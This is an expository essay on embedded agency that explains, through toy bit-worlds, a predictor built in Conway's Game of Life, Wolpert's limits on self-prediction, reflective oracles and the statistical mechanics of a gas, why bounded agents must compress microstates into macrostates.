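# Embedded agents with bounded computation: how they compress microstates into learned patterns

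## Agents that are part of the world they model

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. Animals, people and robots are embedded agents, and so is a program running on a computer, since the computer is part of the world too. Most formal theories of rational choice instead describe a decision-maker outside its environment that receives observations through one channel and sends actions back through another. Being part of the world limits what an agent can know, because it has too little memory and computing time to represent the world in full detail and so has to compress that detail.

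The usual statement of the problem comes from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that uses two characters. Alexei plays a video game, seeing only the screen and touching only the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He may be unsure which game it is, but he knows what each one would do after any series of button presses. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change, and her own decisions are facts about that environment.

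Alexei's mathematical counterpart is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so nobody could run it. This concerns Demski and Garrabrant less than the fact that AIXI defines rationality only for an agent far bigger than the world it is learning about.

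"Embedded Agency" lists four complications that Emmy has and Alexei lacks. She has no well-defined input and output channels, so there is no fixed function from actions to results that she could use to search for the best action. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She can reason about herself and improve herself, so she has to judge whether a change to her own workings would preserve her goals. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and those parts can change and work against one another. The four complications are connected, but the difficulty of modeling the world comes mainly from her being smaller than it.

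MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, an online version of the survey's chapter on the subject, gives the plainest account of how an embedded agent differs from one larger than its environment. The larger agent can hold an exact model of its environment, think through every course of action and, if it is unsure which environment it is in, consider every possible one at once. An embedded agent can't do any of this in a straightforward way, because a full model of its environment would have to include a full model of itself. The chapter's slogan for this is "An agent can't fit inside its own head", but programs that can print their own text complicate it, as a predictor inside the Game of Life will show.

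Ordinary Bayesian reasoning begins with a list of possible worlds and eliminates those that the evidence contradicts. It assumes that the true world is on the list, an assumption known as realizability. Emmy is too small to store even one complete entry. AIXI is far larger, but the assumption fails for it too when its environment contains a second agent running AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that such an environment is not on AIXI's list, so theorems that assume realizability no longer apply. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent smaller than its world needs high-level models, which involve things like tables and chairs.

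### Microstates, macrostates and ontologies

Physics has had terms for this kind of description since the nineteenth century. A microstate is the complete state of a system at the finest level of description in use. For a gas of n molecules, it consists of 6n numbers, three for the position and three for the momentum of each molecule (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics*, 2023). A macrostate is a set of microstates that a description treats as the same. For example, swapping two identical molecules changes the microstate but not the pressure or volume. Every microstate belongs to exactly one macrostate, so the macrostates partition the space of possible microstates. Coarse-graining is the many-to-one map from microstates to macrostates. In the simplest case, this means laying a grid over the space and recording only which cell a particle is in.

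Many grids are possible, and so far there is no reason to prefer one. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, treat an observation as a function on microstates that groups together all those giving the same reading. One instrument's partition can then be finer than another's, or the two can cut across each other. A commenter on the web posting of *Embedded World-Models* gives an example of the latter. One model of society groups people into families, another into organisations and a third into ideologies, and none of these is a higher level than the others.

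Physicists and philosophers still argue about what justifies coarse-graining. The philosopher Redhead called it "one of the most deceitful artifices I have ever come across" in theoretical physics. Robertson (2018), who quotes him in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, thinks he was reacting to a bad justification, that our instruments are imprecise. On her account, a coarse-graining is justified when the variables it keeps evolve by a rule of their own, with no further input from the details it discards. Many coarse-grainings fail that test. If she is right, good macrostates reflect something about the system as well as the limits of what an observer can measure. Shalizi and Moore reach a similar position by a different argument. In their account, observers start with whatever they can measure, then refine how they group microstates until the groups predict their own future.

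An ontology is the set of things and variables that make up the world according to a model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) uses the word for an agent's model of its environment, and observes that if an agent's goals refer to the entities in one model, they may be undefined when it switches to another. An ontology belongs to a single description, whereas a coarse-graining maps one description to another, so an agent can have an ontology without a map connecting it to the microstates.

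### Ten bits in a world of thirty

A toy world of thirty bits, each 0 or 1, shows the effect of size. Ten of the bits are an agent's memory. The memory has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and the world has 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. Each memory state is therefore shared by 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 world states, one for each setting of the other twenty bits.

That count applies to a memory that records nothing. A memory becomes a record when the world's history rules out most combinations of memory state and outside arrangement, so that the memory's contents correlate with what is outside. Ten bits of memory can hold at most ten bits of information about the outside twenty, which leaves an average of 1,024 outside arrangements for each memory state. The agent still has to group arrangements together, but it can do so in many ways, and not every group has to be large. The memory could use 1,023 of its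 states to identify 1,023 particular arrangements exactly, and the last state for the remaining 1,047,553.

A reader of the web posting of *Embedded Agency* objected that many fractals contain perfect miniature copies of themselves, so a part can in principle mirror the whole. Another reader replied that this works only with infinite sets, where a part can have as many elements as the whole, and that real memory is finite. The reply seems right, and it holds even in infinite worlds. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model an embedded agent as an automaton that its environment simulates in a finite region of an unbounded state space. They prove that the size of the automaton's internal state space limits its capacity, so there are always sequences of inputs and outputs it cannot produce. Earlier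 work on learning with limited capacity mostly imposed the limits as separate assumptions, whereas in this model the limit follows from the agent being part of its environment and applies to larger agents too.

Counting only the bits inside an agent can understate its memory, since agents can also store information outside themselves, as people do when they write things down. In experiments with learning agents, *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) found that objects in the environment can serve as external memory, and proved that they reduce the number of observations an agent needs to represent its history. But external memory is also part of the world. If five bits of the world serve as a notebook for the ten-bit agent, it has fifteen bits of storage and fifteen bits left to describe. It could then mirror everything outside itself and its notebook, but it would have no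 room to describe itself. The counting argument therefore depends on how much of the world the agent and its notebooks make up, and it applies to real agents because that fraction is minute.

An agent can store a short law exactly even when it cannot store the state that the law governs. If the thirty bits form a ring, and each bit's next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours, the law is a table of eight one-bit entries, one for each combination of three bits. This table fits in the ten-bit memory, and it would still be eight bits long if the ring had a million cells. The example concerns only size, because many such laws would overwrite a memory that was itself made of cells in the ring.

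Demski and Garrabrant say that, depending on the definitions, an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions and still be able to work out the consequences only very approximately. They call this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs.

### Limits of memory and limits of time

An agent's computation can be bounded by memory, which limits how many distinctions it can hold at once, or by time, which limits how many steps it can take before it needs an answer. The ten-bit agent with the eight-bit law runs out of memory when it tries to write down the state of the ring. An agent with the same law and an enormous memory can still run out of time if it needs to know the ring's state a trillion steps ahead by tomorrow morning.

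Limits on time and limits on memory are distinct constraints. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) proves that any computation a multitape Turing machine (a standard idealised computer) can do in t steps can also be done on such a machine with memory on the order of √(t log t). Constants aside, a million-step computation needs only a few thousand cells. For decades, it was commonly believed that a saving this large was impossible. The result also implies that some problems solvable with s cells of memory need nearly s² steps. An agent with little memory may therefore complete surprisingly long calculations if it has enough time, while an agent with little time may fail at problems that would fit comfortably in its memory.

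### Entropy, mutual information and description length

Entropy measures uncertainty. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p), which is the smallest average number of bits needed to communicate the outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of about 0.81 bits, because its tosses are partly predictable.

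Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is the entropy of the first minus the entropy that remains after learning the second. A roll of a fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Someone who learns only that the result was even still has three equally likely possibilities, or about 1.58 bits of entropy, so learning this provides 1 bit of information about the roll. In the thirty-bit world, the mutual information between the outside twenty bits and the memory cannot exceed ten bits if all arrangements of the outside bits are equally likely.

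Description length is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces or encodes an object. It applies to a single object, whereas entropy applies to a source of outcomes. A million bits that alternate 0101… have a very short description, roughly "repeat 01 half a million times", while a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have none much shorter than the list of tosses. In practice people use a two-part code, which adds the bits needed to state a model to the bits needed to state the data given the model. For 1,000 tosses of a coin with a three-in-four chance of heads, about 10 bits describe the regularity, which is the coin's bias, and about 811 describe the accidents of the individual tosses, for a total of 821 bits compared with 1,000 for the raw list.

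Entropy and shortest-program length both assume an observer with unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why this matters with a secure pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string. The string has only as much entropy as the seed, but an observer with a realistic time budget can barely distinguish it from pure noise. The paper therefore caps the running time in the two-part code, and notes that memory could be capped in much the same way. It defines epiplexity as the length of the best model under the cap, which measures the structure that an observer with that budget can extract.

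### Three questions inside the word "lossy"

A compressed file is lossy if the original cannot be rebuilt from it. Calling an agent's knowledge of its world lossy conflates three separate questions.

A bank balance shows the difference. Suppose an account opens at zero, and over a month the owner earns £900, pays £400 in rent and spends £60 on food, leaving a balance of £440. Recoverability is how much of the microstate (here the list of transactions) someone could reconstruct from the summary. Someone who saw only the balance could reconstruct very little, because infinitely many lists add up to £440.

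A summary is sufficient for a given target if it predicts that target as well as the microstate would. If the target is whether a £300 payment will clear tomorrow, and the bank checks only the balance, then £440 is as good as the full list. If the target is what will leave the account next month, the list is better because it includes the rent. When the target is the future of whatever one is observing, Shalizi and Moore define sufficiency numerically. A way of grouping past histories is sufficient when its mutual information with the future equals that of the entire past. They also warn that accurate prediction can be trivial, since grouping all possibilities into a single macrostate lets one predict with perfect accuracy that the system will stay in it.

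A summary is derivable if a bounded agent could compute it from the microstate and the laws, which here are the bank's rules about fees and interest. Anyone could compute the balance from three transactions, but nobody could do it from ten million with a pencil in one afternoon. A customer who has the complete list in encrypted form but no key can't compute the balance either, even though the file determines it.

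The answers to the three questions vary independently. In the encrypted case, the balance is the same number as before and just as useful to the cashier, but the customer can no longer derive it. A random sample of ten entries from a long statement is easy to derive and preserves some of the list, but it is nearly useless for telling whether a payment will clear. Calling a summary lossy answers only the question of whether the details can be recovered from it. In argument, though, the word also tends to suggest that the summary is insufficient, when used as a criticism, or that anyone with the full details could derive it, when used as a reassurance ("it's *only* a lossy summary"). All three questions are asked about each of the eight cases that follow, from the predictor in a cellular automaton to two agents with different concepts.

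### Two claims

The cases bear on two claims. The first is that agents must work with macrostates because they are embedded in the world and have bounded computation. The second is that the representations they learn are therefore lossy summaries of a deeper ontology.

An agent that is a small part of its world cannot have a separate internal state for each state of that world, so it must treat some of them alike. This counting argument partly supports the claim about macrostates. However, it still allows the agent to know a few special states or a short law exactly, and it gives no reason to prefer groupings like temperature or tables to arbitrary ones. What makes some groupings useful must come from the dynamics of the world, the agent's goals or the time it has to think.

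A high-level model is not always a coarse-graining of microstates. Demski and Garrabrant remark that models at different levels may seriously contradict one another, and a model that contradicts the microstates does not summarize them, even lossily. Good predictions don't show that a model is a coarse-graining either, because an agent could forecast well while being wrong about what the world contains. A Bayesian agent that gives a hypothesis a prior probability of 1/1,024 will never fall more than 10 bits behind that hypothesis in total predictive score, even if the true hypothesis is not among those it considers. But in that case, as Demski and Garrabrant also note, its estimates of latent variables, which it infers rather than observes, may be bad.

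Finzi and colleagues argue, by contrast, that an observer with limited computing time can learn more structure than the process that generated its data contains. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells governed by a few lines of rules. An observer with unlimited computing power would simply run the rules. A bounded observer does better to learn what kinds of object appear on the grid and how they behave. A catalogue of those objects and their behaviour can be longer than the rules, even though it leaves out much of the grid's state.

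## A predictor built inside the Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life, the first of the eight cases, is simple enough that one can count an embedded agent's limits cell by cell. Its world is an unbounded grid of square cells, each either live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, which touch it along an edge or at a corner. All the cells update together, once per step, under the same rule. A cell will be live at the next step if it has exactly three live neighbours, or if it is already live and has exactly two. Otherwise it will be dead. The microstate is the full list of live cells.

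People have built a universal Turing machine out of live cells under these rules, so a large enough pattern can run any program. A predicting machine could therefore be made of Life cells, with an input region where someone can write a question about the grid, some memory, a processor, and a display that shows one pattern of cells for "yes" and another for "no". This is a thought experiment, so nobody needs to build the machine. Lewandowski and colleagues similarly use Life as an example of a world that could contain an agent made of that world's own parts, and add that they aren't suggesting anyone program one there.

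### The data it would need

Suppose the machine has to predict a 10 by 10 block of cells outside itself. A cell's next state depends on the 3 by 3 square centred on it. Its state two steps ahead depends on a 5 by 5 square, because each neighbour's next state depends on that neighbour's own neighbours. Every further step adds another ring, so the state of an n by n block k steps ahead depends on the current states of (n + 2k)² cells. For the 10 by 10 block, that is 144 cells for one step ahead, 900 for ten steps and 44,100 for a hundred. These counts are upper limits, since some of the cells may turn out not to affect the block.

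Influence in Life spreads by at most one cell per step, and the same limit applies to the machine's sensors. The block's state at step 100 can depend on cells up to 100 cells beyond its edge. Even if the display were in the middle of the block, a signal from the farthest of the 44,100 cells would take 105 steps to reach it, five steps too late. The signal would take even longer to reach a display anywhere else. So no machine inside Life, however large or fast, can observe everything that might affect the block in time to predict its state. It has to rely on something else, such as a builder who arranged the surroundings in advance, or a regularity that makes most of the cells irrelevant.

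### The work it would have to do

Suppose the machine already has all 44,100 values. To simulate the block's future directly, it must compute a 208 by 208 square for the first step, a 206 by 206 square for the second, and so on down to the 10 by 10 block at the hundredth, for a total of 1,521,400 cell updates. The grid performs these in 100 steps because all its cells update at the same time. The machine would have to average more than 15,000 updates per step to finish by the time the predicted event occurs.

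Extra processors speed up the simulation only up to a point. A part that simulates one cell has to count the live cells among its eight neighbours and apply the rule. The part is itself built from Life cells, so it takes up many of them and needs many steps for each update. If it needs 1,000 steps, a cell-by-cell simulation runs 1,000 times slower than the world, no matter how many such parts work in parallel. Lewandowski and colleagues list both constraints, a minimum size and a simulation overhead. They conclude that an embedded automaton generally can't take in, process and output information at its environment's level of detail or on its timescale.

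Simulation isn't always necessary. A 2 by 2 square of live cells with nothing near it never changes, because each of its cells has exactly three live neighbours and each dead cell around it has at most two. A machine that recognises the square can say at once what it will look like in a trillion steps. But no program has a shortcut for every pattern. If one could always tell whether a pattern would eventually die out, it could also tell whether any given program ever stops, and Turing proved that no program can do that. (How common shortcuts are is the subject of computational irreducibility, which belongs with the later case on cellular automata.)

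A macrostate the machine's designer might settle for, such as the number of live cells in the block, does badly on all three questions. Little of the microstate can be recovered from the count, since a count of 50 fits about 10²⁹ arrangements of the block. The count isn't sufficient even for predicting itself. Four live cells in a 2 by 2 square stay alive, while four scattered far apart are all dead one step later. The present count is derivable from the microstate by adding up 100 cells, but there is no obvious way to get the count a hundred steps ahead without the 1.5 million updates. The machine has to leave things out because it lacks memory and time, but doing so does not by itself reduce the computation needed for prediction. Recurring patterns such as gliders, which a later case covers, are more promising than raw counts.

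### A question about its own answer

More memory, faster parts and better data would ease many of these difficulties, but not the next one. Suppose someone asks the machine whether its display will read "no" at step 500, and the machine has to answer on that display at that step. If it shows "yes", the answer is false because the display doesn't read "no". If it shows "no", the answer is false because the display does read "no". Logicians call this a diagonal argument. The question is well posed, and an observer outside the grid could answer it by running the pattern forward, even though the machine can't.

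In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert turned this into a theorem about any device that gathers information about a universe it is part of. He defines an inference device as a pair of functions on the set of all histories that the laws of physics allow. The setup function X gives how the device starts out, including which question it faces, and the conclusion function Y gives its final yes-or-no answer. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "does the quantity have this value?" in every history with that setup. The definition doesn't depend on how the device works, so it covers observation and memory as well as prediction.

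A tiny example in Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, has only three possible histories. Here it is with weather filled in as the quantity:

| History | Setup | Device's answer | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | clear |
| b | 2 | no | clear |
| c | 1 | no | cloudy |

With setup 1, the device answers "will it be clear?" correctly in both a and c. With setup 2, it always answers "no" to "will it be cloudy?", which is correct only because b is the only history with that setup and the weather in b is clear. So the device infers the weather. This standard is lenient, and Wolpert accepts that it counts answers that are right by accident.

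No device can meet even this lenient standard when the quantity is its own answer, because it would need a setup under which it outputs "yes" in exactly those histories where it outputs "no". So every device has at least one yes-or-no quantity that it can't infer. The proof doesn't depend on speed, memory or chaos, and it holds even in a finite, deterministic universe and for devices more powerful than any Turing machine. Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every position and force and could therefore predict the whole future. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong in a limited sense, because no such intellect inside the universe could be sure of being right about everything.

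The device can fail on a question that doesn't seem to be about it. In Wolpert's illustration, a computer gives its answer at one time, and the question concerns the state of the universe at a later time. H is the set of later states that evolve from states in which the computer is answering "yes". If the computer is asked whether the universe will be outside H, it can't be sure of answering correctly, even if its program contains the right answer. In Life, the argument also requires some trace of the answer to survive until the later time. Two different states never evolve into the same state in classical mechanics, but they can in Life. For example, a grid with one live cell and an empty grid are both empty a step later. If the grid loses every trace of the answer before the later time, a "no" might be correct.

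Adding a second machine doesn't remove the limit. Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice is answering "yes", and Alice has to say whether Bob is *not* answering "yes". If Bob is right, their answers match, and if Alice is right, they differ, so at least one of them is wrong. More generally, Wolpert proves that two devices can't infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Putting a supervisor in charge of several machines doesn't help either, because the supervisor and the machines together form one device, and the original theorem applies to that device.

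These results are easy to overstate. Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity, some possible device can infer it, and he says the limits often don't matter to someone who cares about a particular set of questions. Some questions about oneself also lead to no contradiction. If the machine is asked whether its answer will be "yes", either answer is correct. A thermostat's designer can allow for the thermostat's effect on the room, and Wolpert cites control theory against earlier writers who said that a prediction can't account for its own effects.

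In the theorem, the quantity that the machine fails to predict has only two values, so it is as coarse as a macrostate can be without being trivial. An agent short of memory or time can sometimes get by with predicting a coarser quantity, but here any coarser quantity would be trivial.

### Programs that describe themselves

A program can contain a complete description of itself without an infinite regress. A quine, for example, is a program that prints its own source code. It typically contains a piece of text and some instructions. The text spells out the instructions, and the instructions print the text twice, once as a quotation and once as code. Demski and Garrabrant use this trick in one of their thought experiments, where the source code of an agent and the source code of its universe refer to each other. A machine in Life could likewise contain the rules and the starting pattern of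 the whole grid. Quines are a well-known counterexample to the slogan that an agent can't fit inside its own head. The objection is that if a part can hold a full description of the whole, being embedded doesn't force an agent to leave anything out.

The objection is right about descriptions if the thing described is regular enough. A machine with a million bits of state can't store a literal copy of them all and still have bits left to read it with. A quine avoids this problem by storing a text shorter than the whole program and using instructions to regenerate the rest. A short description also exists for a grid that is empty apart from the machine, but almost certainly not for one whose cells were initially set by coin tosses.

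A perfect description of the grid isn't enough for the machine to predict what will happen. Suppose the machine has such a description, itself included, and simulates the grid at half speed, which is a generous assumption. At step 1,000, the simulation has reached step 500, the simulation inside it has reached step 250, and the one inside that has reached step 125. The machine has only computed what it was doing at step 500, which it could have retrieved sooner from an ordinary memory. Self-description doesn't help with the diagonal question either, since a machine with its full source code still can't correctly answer whether its answer will be "no".

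In terms of the three questions, a quine shows that something small inside the world can sometimes be enough to recover the world's starting microstate. It doesn't help the agent predict the future, which is a matter of derivability. Many formal theories of knowledge hide this difference because they assume logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Wolpert gives the example of someone who learns the product of two huge primes. The product determines the primes, so by these theories the person knows them too, even without a computer to find them. He calls this absurd. In his own account of knowledge, which extends inference devices, an agent can know A, and know that A implies B, without knowing B.

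### Oracles that answer at random

One way to avoid the diagonal contradiction is to give up certainty. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can, such as whether a given program ever stops. Normally, an oracle can't answer questions about machines that consult it. Those questions need a stronger oracle, which has the same limit, and so on without end. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that can answer questions about machines that consult it, and that avoids contradiction by answering some of them randomly.

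Suppose a machine asks the oracle, "Am I more likely to output yes than no?" and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always outputs no, so the oracle is wrong, and it is also wrong if it always answers no. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the machine outputs yes exactly half the time. That is the threshold in the question, where the oracle may give either answer. Rock-paper-scissors is similar. The players can't both predict each other and win, but if each plays every move at random a third of the time, neither can gain by changing strategy.

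This doesn't contradict Wolpert's theorem, which applies to devices of any computing power but concerns only answers that are guaranteed to be right. A reflective oracle gives up that guarantee in just the cases where it would lead to a contradiction. This makes it possible to describe an agent as an ordinary part of the environment, whereas classical game theory has to list the players separately. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the idea to agents that predict their whole universe, including themselves. It defines an oracle for a predictor whose hypotheses include universes containing agents that use the same predictor, and proves that such an oracle exists.

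This is little help to a machine made of Life cells. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents built on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power, just as AIXI does. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports a slightly weaker requirement for some reflective oracles, though not all. These are limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its guess at each answer until the guess is right, but can never signal that it has finished. The same paper says the assumption that all the agents in a world share one oracle is hard to justify. Reflective oracles show that a world can contain agents that reason about one another without contradiction, but not how an agent with limited time could be one of them.

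### Is abstraction enough?

The machine in Life therefore has trouble both because it is small and slow and because it is part of what it predicts. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, claimed in his 2019 post "Embedded Agency via Abstraction" that the problems of embedded agency mostly reduce to problems of abstraction. An agent smaller than its world has to throw information away. If we understood which information it can throw away and still answer the questions it cares about, most of the other problems should become much easier. Demski raised self-reference in reply.

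Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty in their survey with an example. Someone wants to map the route of a road that is still under construction, but the builders will see the map and build the road so as to prove it wrong. The trouble, they write, is that "because the map is in the world, different maps create different worlds". Making the map more abstract doesn't help, because the builders can just as easily falsify a map that shows only that the road will pass north of the river. Wolpert makes the same point formally with his two-valued quantity.

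So Demski seems right that abstraction leaves part of the problem unsolved. Wentworth's "mostly" may still be fair, because few of the questions a forager or an engineer has to answer depend on the answer given. The rest are hard because of the 44,100 cells and 1.5 million updates, and a good theory of abstraction would help a great deal with those.

### Agents that have to keep learning

Lewandowski and colleagues adopt Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, that the world is bigger than the agent. An agent may then be unable to store the best fixed solution to its problem, and should keep learning by adjusting an approximate solution as its circumstances change.

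Lewandowski and colleagues base their version of the idea on a "universal-local environment", which can run any program and where one rule, the same everywhere, determines each cell's next state from a bounded neighbourhood. Life satisfies both conditions. An embedded automaton is a finite region of this environment with input, output and internal cells, a function that updates the internal state, and another that chooses the output. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the input cells are exactly the surrounding cells that can affect the interior over the next k steps, the automaton relates to the rest of the world as a reinforcement learning agent relates to an environment whose full state it can't see. An agent made of the same stuff as its world can therefore still have a clear boundary with inputs and outputs, which Demski and Garrabrant say embedded agents lack, although here the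 boundary is an assumption.

The number of internal states limits the automaton's capacity. If its input never changes, a machine with 1,024 internal states must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and repeat itself from then on, so it can't produce a pattern with a longer period on its own. It is a finite-state machine in a world that can compute anything a Turing machine can.

Lewandowski and colleagues propose measuring how well such an agent adapts with a quantity they call interactivity. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's inputs and outputs over the next T steps, minus the length of the shortest program that produces them given the agent's past. An agent that always outputs 0 scores near zero because its future is simple to begin with. One that outputs coin tosses also scores near zero because its past doesn't help describe its future. An agent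 that remembers a random-looking string of 1,000 bits and repeats it scores nearly 1,000, because producing the string from scratch takes a long program, but a very short one is enough given the past.

Their first theorem is that an agent's greatest possible interactivity has upper and lower bounds that depend on its capacity, so a bigger agent can reach a higher score. To prove the upper bound, they treat the behaviour as something the automaton generates. But the definition also counts inputs, so an environment that kept repeating a million-bit message would seem to give even a two-state automaton a very high score. The bound looks safest when the agent's inputs are its own outputs.

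Program length is uncomputable in general, so the second theorem concerns a practical measure that uses prediction error instead. The agent contains a predictor of its own future behaviour. The agent's score is the error this predictor would make if it were frozen now, minus the error it makes if it goes on learning. According to the theorem, an agent seeking a high score is limited by its capacity, and if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. Part of this follows from the definition, because if the predictor stops learning, the two errors are equal and the score is zero.

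The experiment used agents that observed only their own actions. Each action was a list of 1,000 numbers. A policy network chose the next action from the previous one, and a linear predictor forecast future actions. At every step, the program simulated the policy's next ten actions and compared the errors of two copies of the predictor, one frozen and one that learned during the simulation. It then adjusted the policy to increase the learning copy's advantage over the frozen one. A successful policy therefore had to produce actions that its predictor could not yet forecast but could learn to.

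Lewandowski and colleagues tried two kinds of policy: deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, and deep ReLU networks, which also replace negative numbers with zero between layers. The ReLU networks collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure. The linear networks sustained their interactivity. Their actions came to resemble a wave that slowly changed shape, so a fixed linear predictor could follow them for a short stretch, but only a learning one could follow them for long. Widening these networks raised the score slightly, and deepening them raised it a lot. A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer could, so the extra depth seems to have helped by letting the network change faster.

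The paper says that unstable training may explain part of the gap in adaptation between simple and complicated networks. The training method differentiates through ten steps of learning in networks up to four layers deep, which makes the calculation effectively up to 40 layers deep. The theory and the experiment support only the claim that, by this measure, a finite agent does best if it never stops learning. They don't show which macrostates the agent will form as it learns. The score depends on how much of the agent's behaviour becomes predictable through learning, so two agents could reach the same score with entirely different groupings of the world's states.

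### Making the world easier to predict

The agents in that experiment produced the behaviour they had to predict. Embedded agents in general can do this to some extent, because their outputs change the world. Suppose the predictor in Life has to say what the 10 by 10 block will contain at step 100. It might try to work out the answer from the surrounding cells. If it had the means, it might instead clear the block, keep it clear, and answer "nothing".

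Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, measures the difference between the two strategies in bits. His agents sense and act through "bridge interfaces", such as cameras, grippers or search tools, whose behaviour depends partly on the agent and partly on the world. He proves that an agent that predicts a final state perfectly must have at least as much information about the initial state in memory as the final state preserves. If the final state preserves everything, the agent needs enough memory to identify the whole initial state, which takes 100 bits for a block of 100 cells in which every arrangement is equally likely. If the agent wipes the block instead, the final state preserves nothing about the original arrangement, so the agent can predict it perfectly without knowing what was there.

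In one of his test problems, the hidden state is four bits long, and the agent can either inspect it and leave it alone or overwrite the target with zeros. Both choices let the agent predict the target perfectly, so an agent that minimises prediction error has no reason to prefer inspection. But if a later task depends on the four hidden bits, an agent that chose to overwrite has to guess them, and it succeeds one time in sixteen.

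The paper is a working draft by a single author, who says he used a language model to propose theorem statements and draft candidate proofs. Its test problems are tiny. The claim about overwriting doesn't depend on any of this, because its proof takes a couple of lines and anyone can check it. It is harder to tell when an agent has the power to overwrite. Under Csaky's bound, an agent that can force the world into any state it chooses needs at least as many bits of action as the world has bits of state. A small agent in a large grid therefore can't dictate the whole microstate, just as it can't store it. At most, it might overwrite a small region, where a macrostate as crude as "empty" can predict the region's future perfectly because the agent has made it true.

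## The temperature of a gas

Three numbers are enough to predict most of what people measure in a gas, whereas the number of live cells in a block of Life is a poor guide even to its own future. For example, 10²² atoms of argon at room temperature and atmospheric pressure fill about 0.4 litres, a cube 7.4 centimetres on a side.

### Storing the microstate

The microstate consists of six numbers for each atom. At 32 bits per number, that is 192 bits per atom and about 1.9 × 10²⁴ bits for the whole gas, enough to fill twelve billion 20-terabyte hard drives. Energy, volume and the number of atoms together take 96 bits at the same precision.

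Those 96 bits are enough to calculate the pressure. In a thin gas of single atoms, the pressure is two-thirds of the energy of motion divided by the volume. Here the energy is about 62 joules and the volume 0.00041 cubic metres, which gives about 101,000 pascals, or one atmosphere. Temperature is proportional to the average energy per atom, so it can be calculated from the same numbers.

An agent can recover almost nothing about the individual atoms from the three numbers. In principle, adding up 10²² terms from the microstate would give the energy. No real agent could do that, but a thermometer makes the sum unnecessary because its reading depends directly on the average energy. Predicting the energy of an isolated gas is easier still because it stays the same, unlike the live count in Life.

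### How collisions use up precision

A reason to store the full record is that an agent can predict much more from it than from the three numbers. The agent can use it to follow individual atoms from one collision to the next, but only for a fraction of a nanosecond.

We can treat the atoms as hard spheres 0.36 nanometres across. An atom that arrives at a collision slightly to one side of its recorded position touches the other atom at a slightly different point and leaves at a slightly different angle. The error in the angle is roughly the sideways error divided by the width of an atom. The atom then travels about 71 nanometres, on average, before its next collision, and by then the sideways error has grown by a factor of about 71/0.36, or nearly 200.

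A 32-bit number locates an atom in this box to within 0.017 nanometres, a twentieth of the atom's width. After one collision the error is about 3.5 nanometres, or ten atom widths, which is too large to predict which atom it will hit next. Collisions come about 0.18 nanoseconds apart. With 64 bits per number, the record would be precise enough until about the fifth collision, less than a nanosecond away. Each collision loses seven to eight bits of precision, so following the paths for one second would take roughly 43 billion bits for each number.

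The round shape of the atoms matters here because a curved surface spreads two neighbouring paths apart, whereas a flat wall reflects them at the same angle. A ball alone in a rectangular box follows a simple formula, but Wolfram Science's *Billiards* notes that fixed circular obstacles can make its motion sensitive to tiny differences in its starting position.

In a real gas, quantum mechanics rules out the extra precision, and even the 32-bit record is more exact than the uncertainty principle allows. If an argon atom's position is known to within 0.017 nanometres, its velocity is uncertain by at least 46 metres per second, more than a tenth of its average speed.

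John Wentworth (2025) argues in *The Plan* that this kind of error growth limits any real observer, even a superintelligence. The observer starts with some uncertainty about the atoms, and every collision multiplies it. After a short time, the observer can do no better than a Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, the standard formula for how the speeds of atoms in a gas are spread out. That distribution depends only on the energy, the volume and the number of atoms, so once the observer knows these three numbers, no feasible measurement of the microstate would improve the prediction of the gas's motion.

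Pressure remains predictable because it results from a vast number of impacts. About 2 × 10¹⁷ atoms hit each square centimetre of wall every microsecond, and that number varies randomly by only about two parts in a billion. The pressure does not depend on which atoms they are. Collisions transfer energy between atoms without changing the total.

The LessWrong post *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* makes the contrast between the two kinds of prediction more exact. It considers a function that turns a million input bits into one output bit, with a coin toss deciding the output for each possible input. Someone who has the whole table of outputs and knows all but 50 of the input bits still faces 2⁵⁰ possible inputs. Very nearly half of these give an output of 1, so the person has less than 10⁻¹⁵ of a bit of information about the output. Almost all functions with a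 million input bits behave this way. A majority vote is an exception, because 50 unknown votes out of a million rarely change the result.

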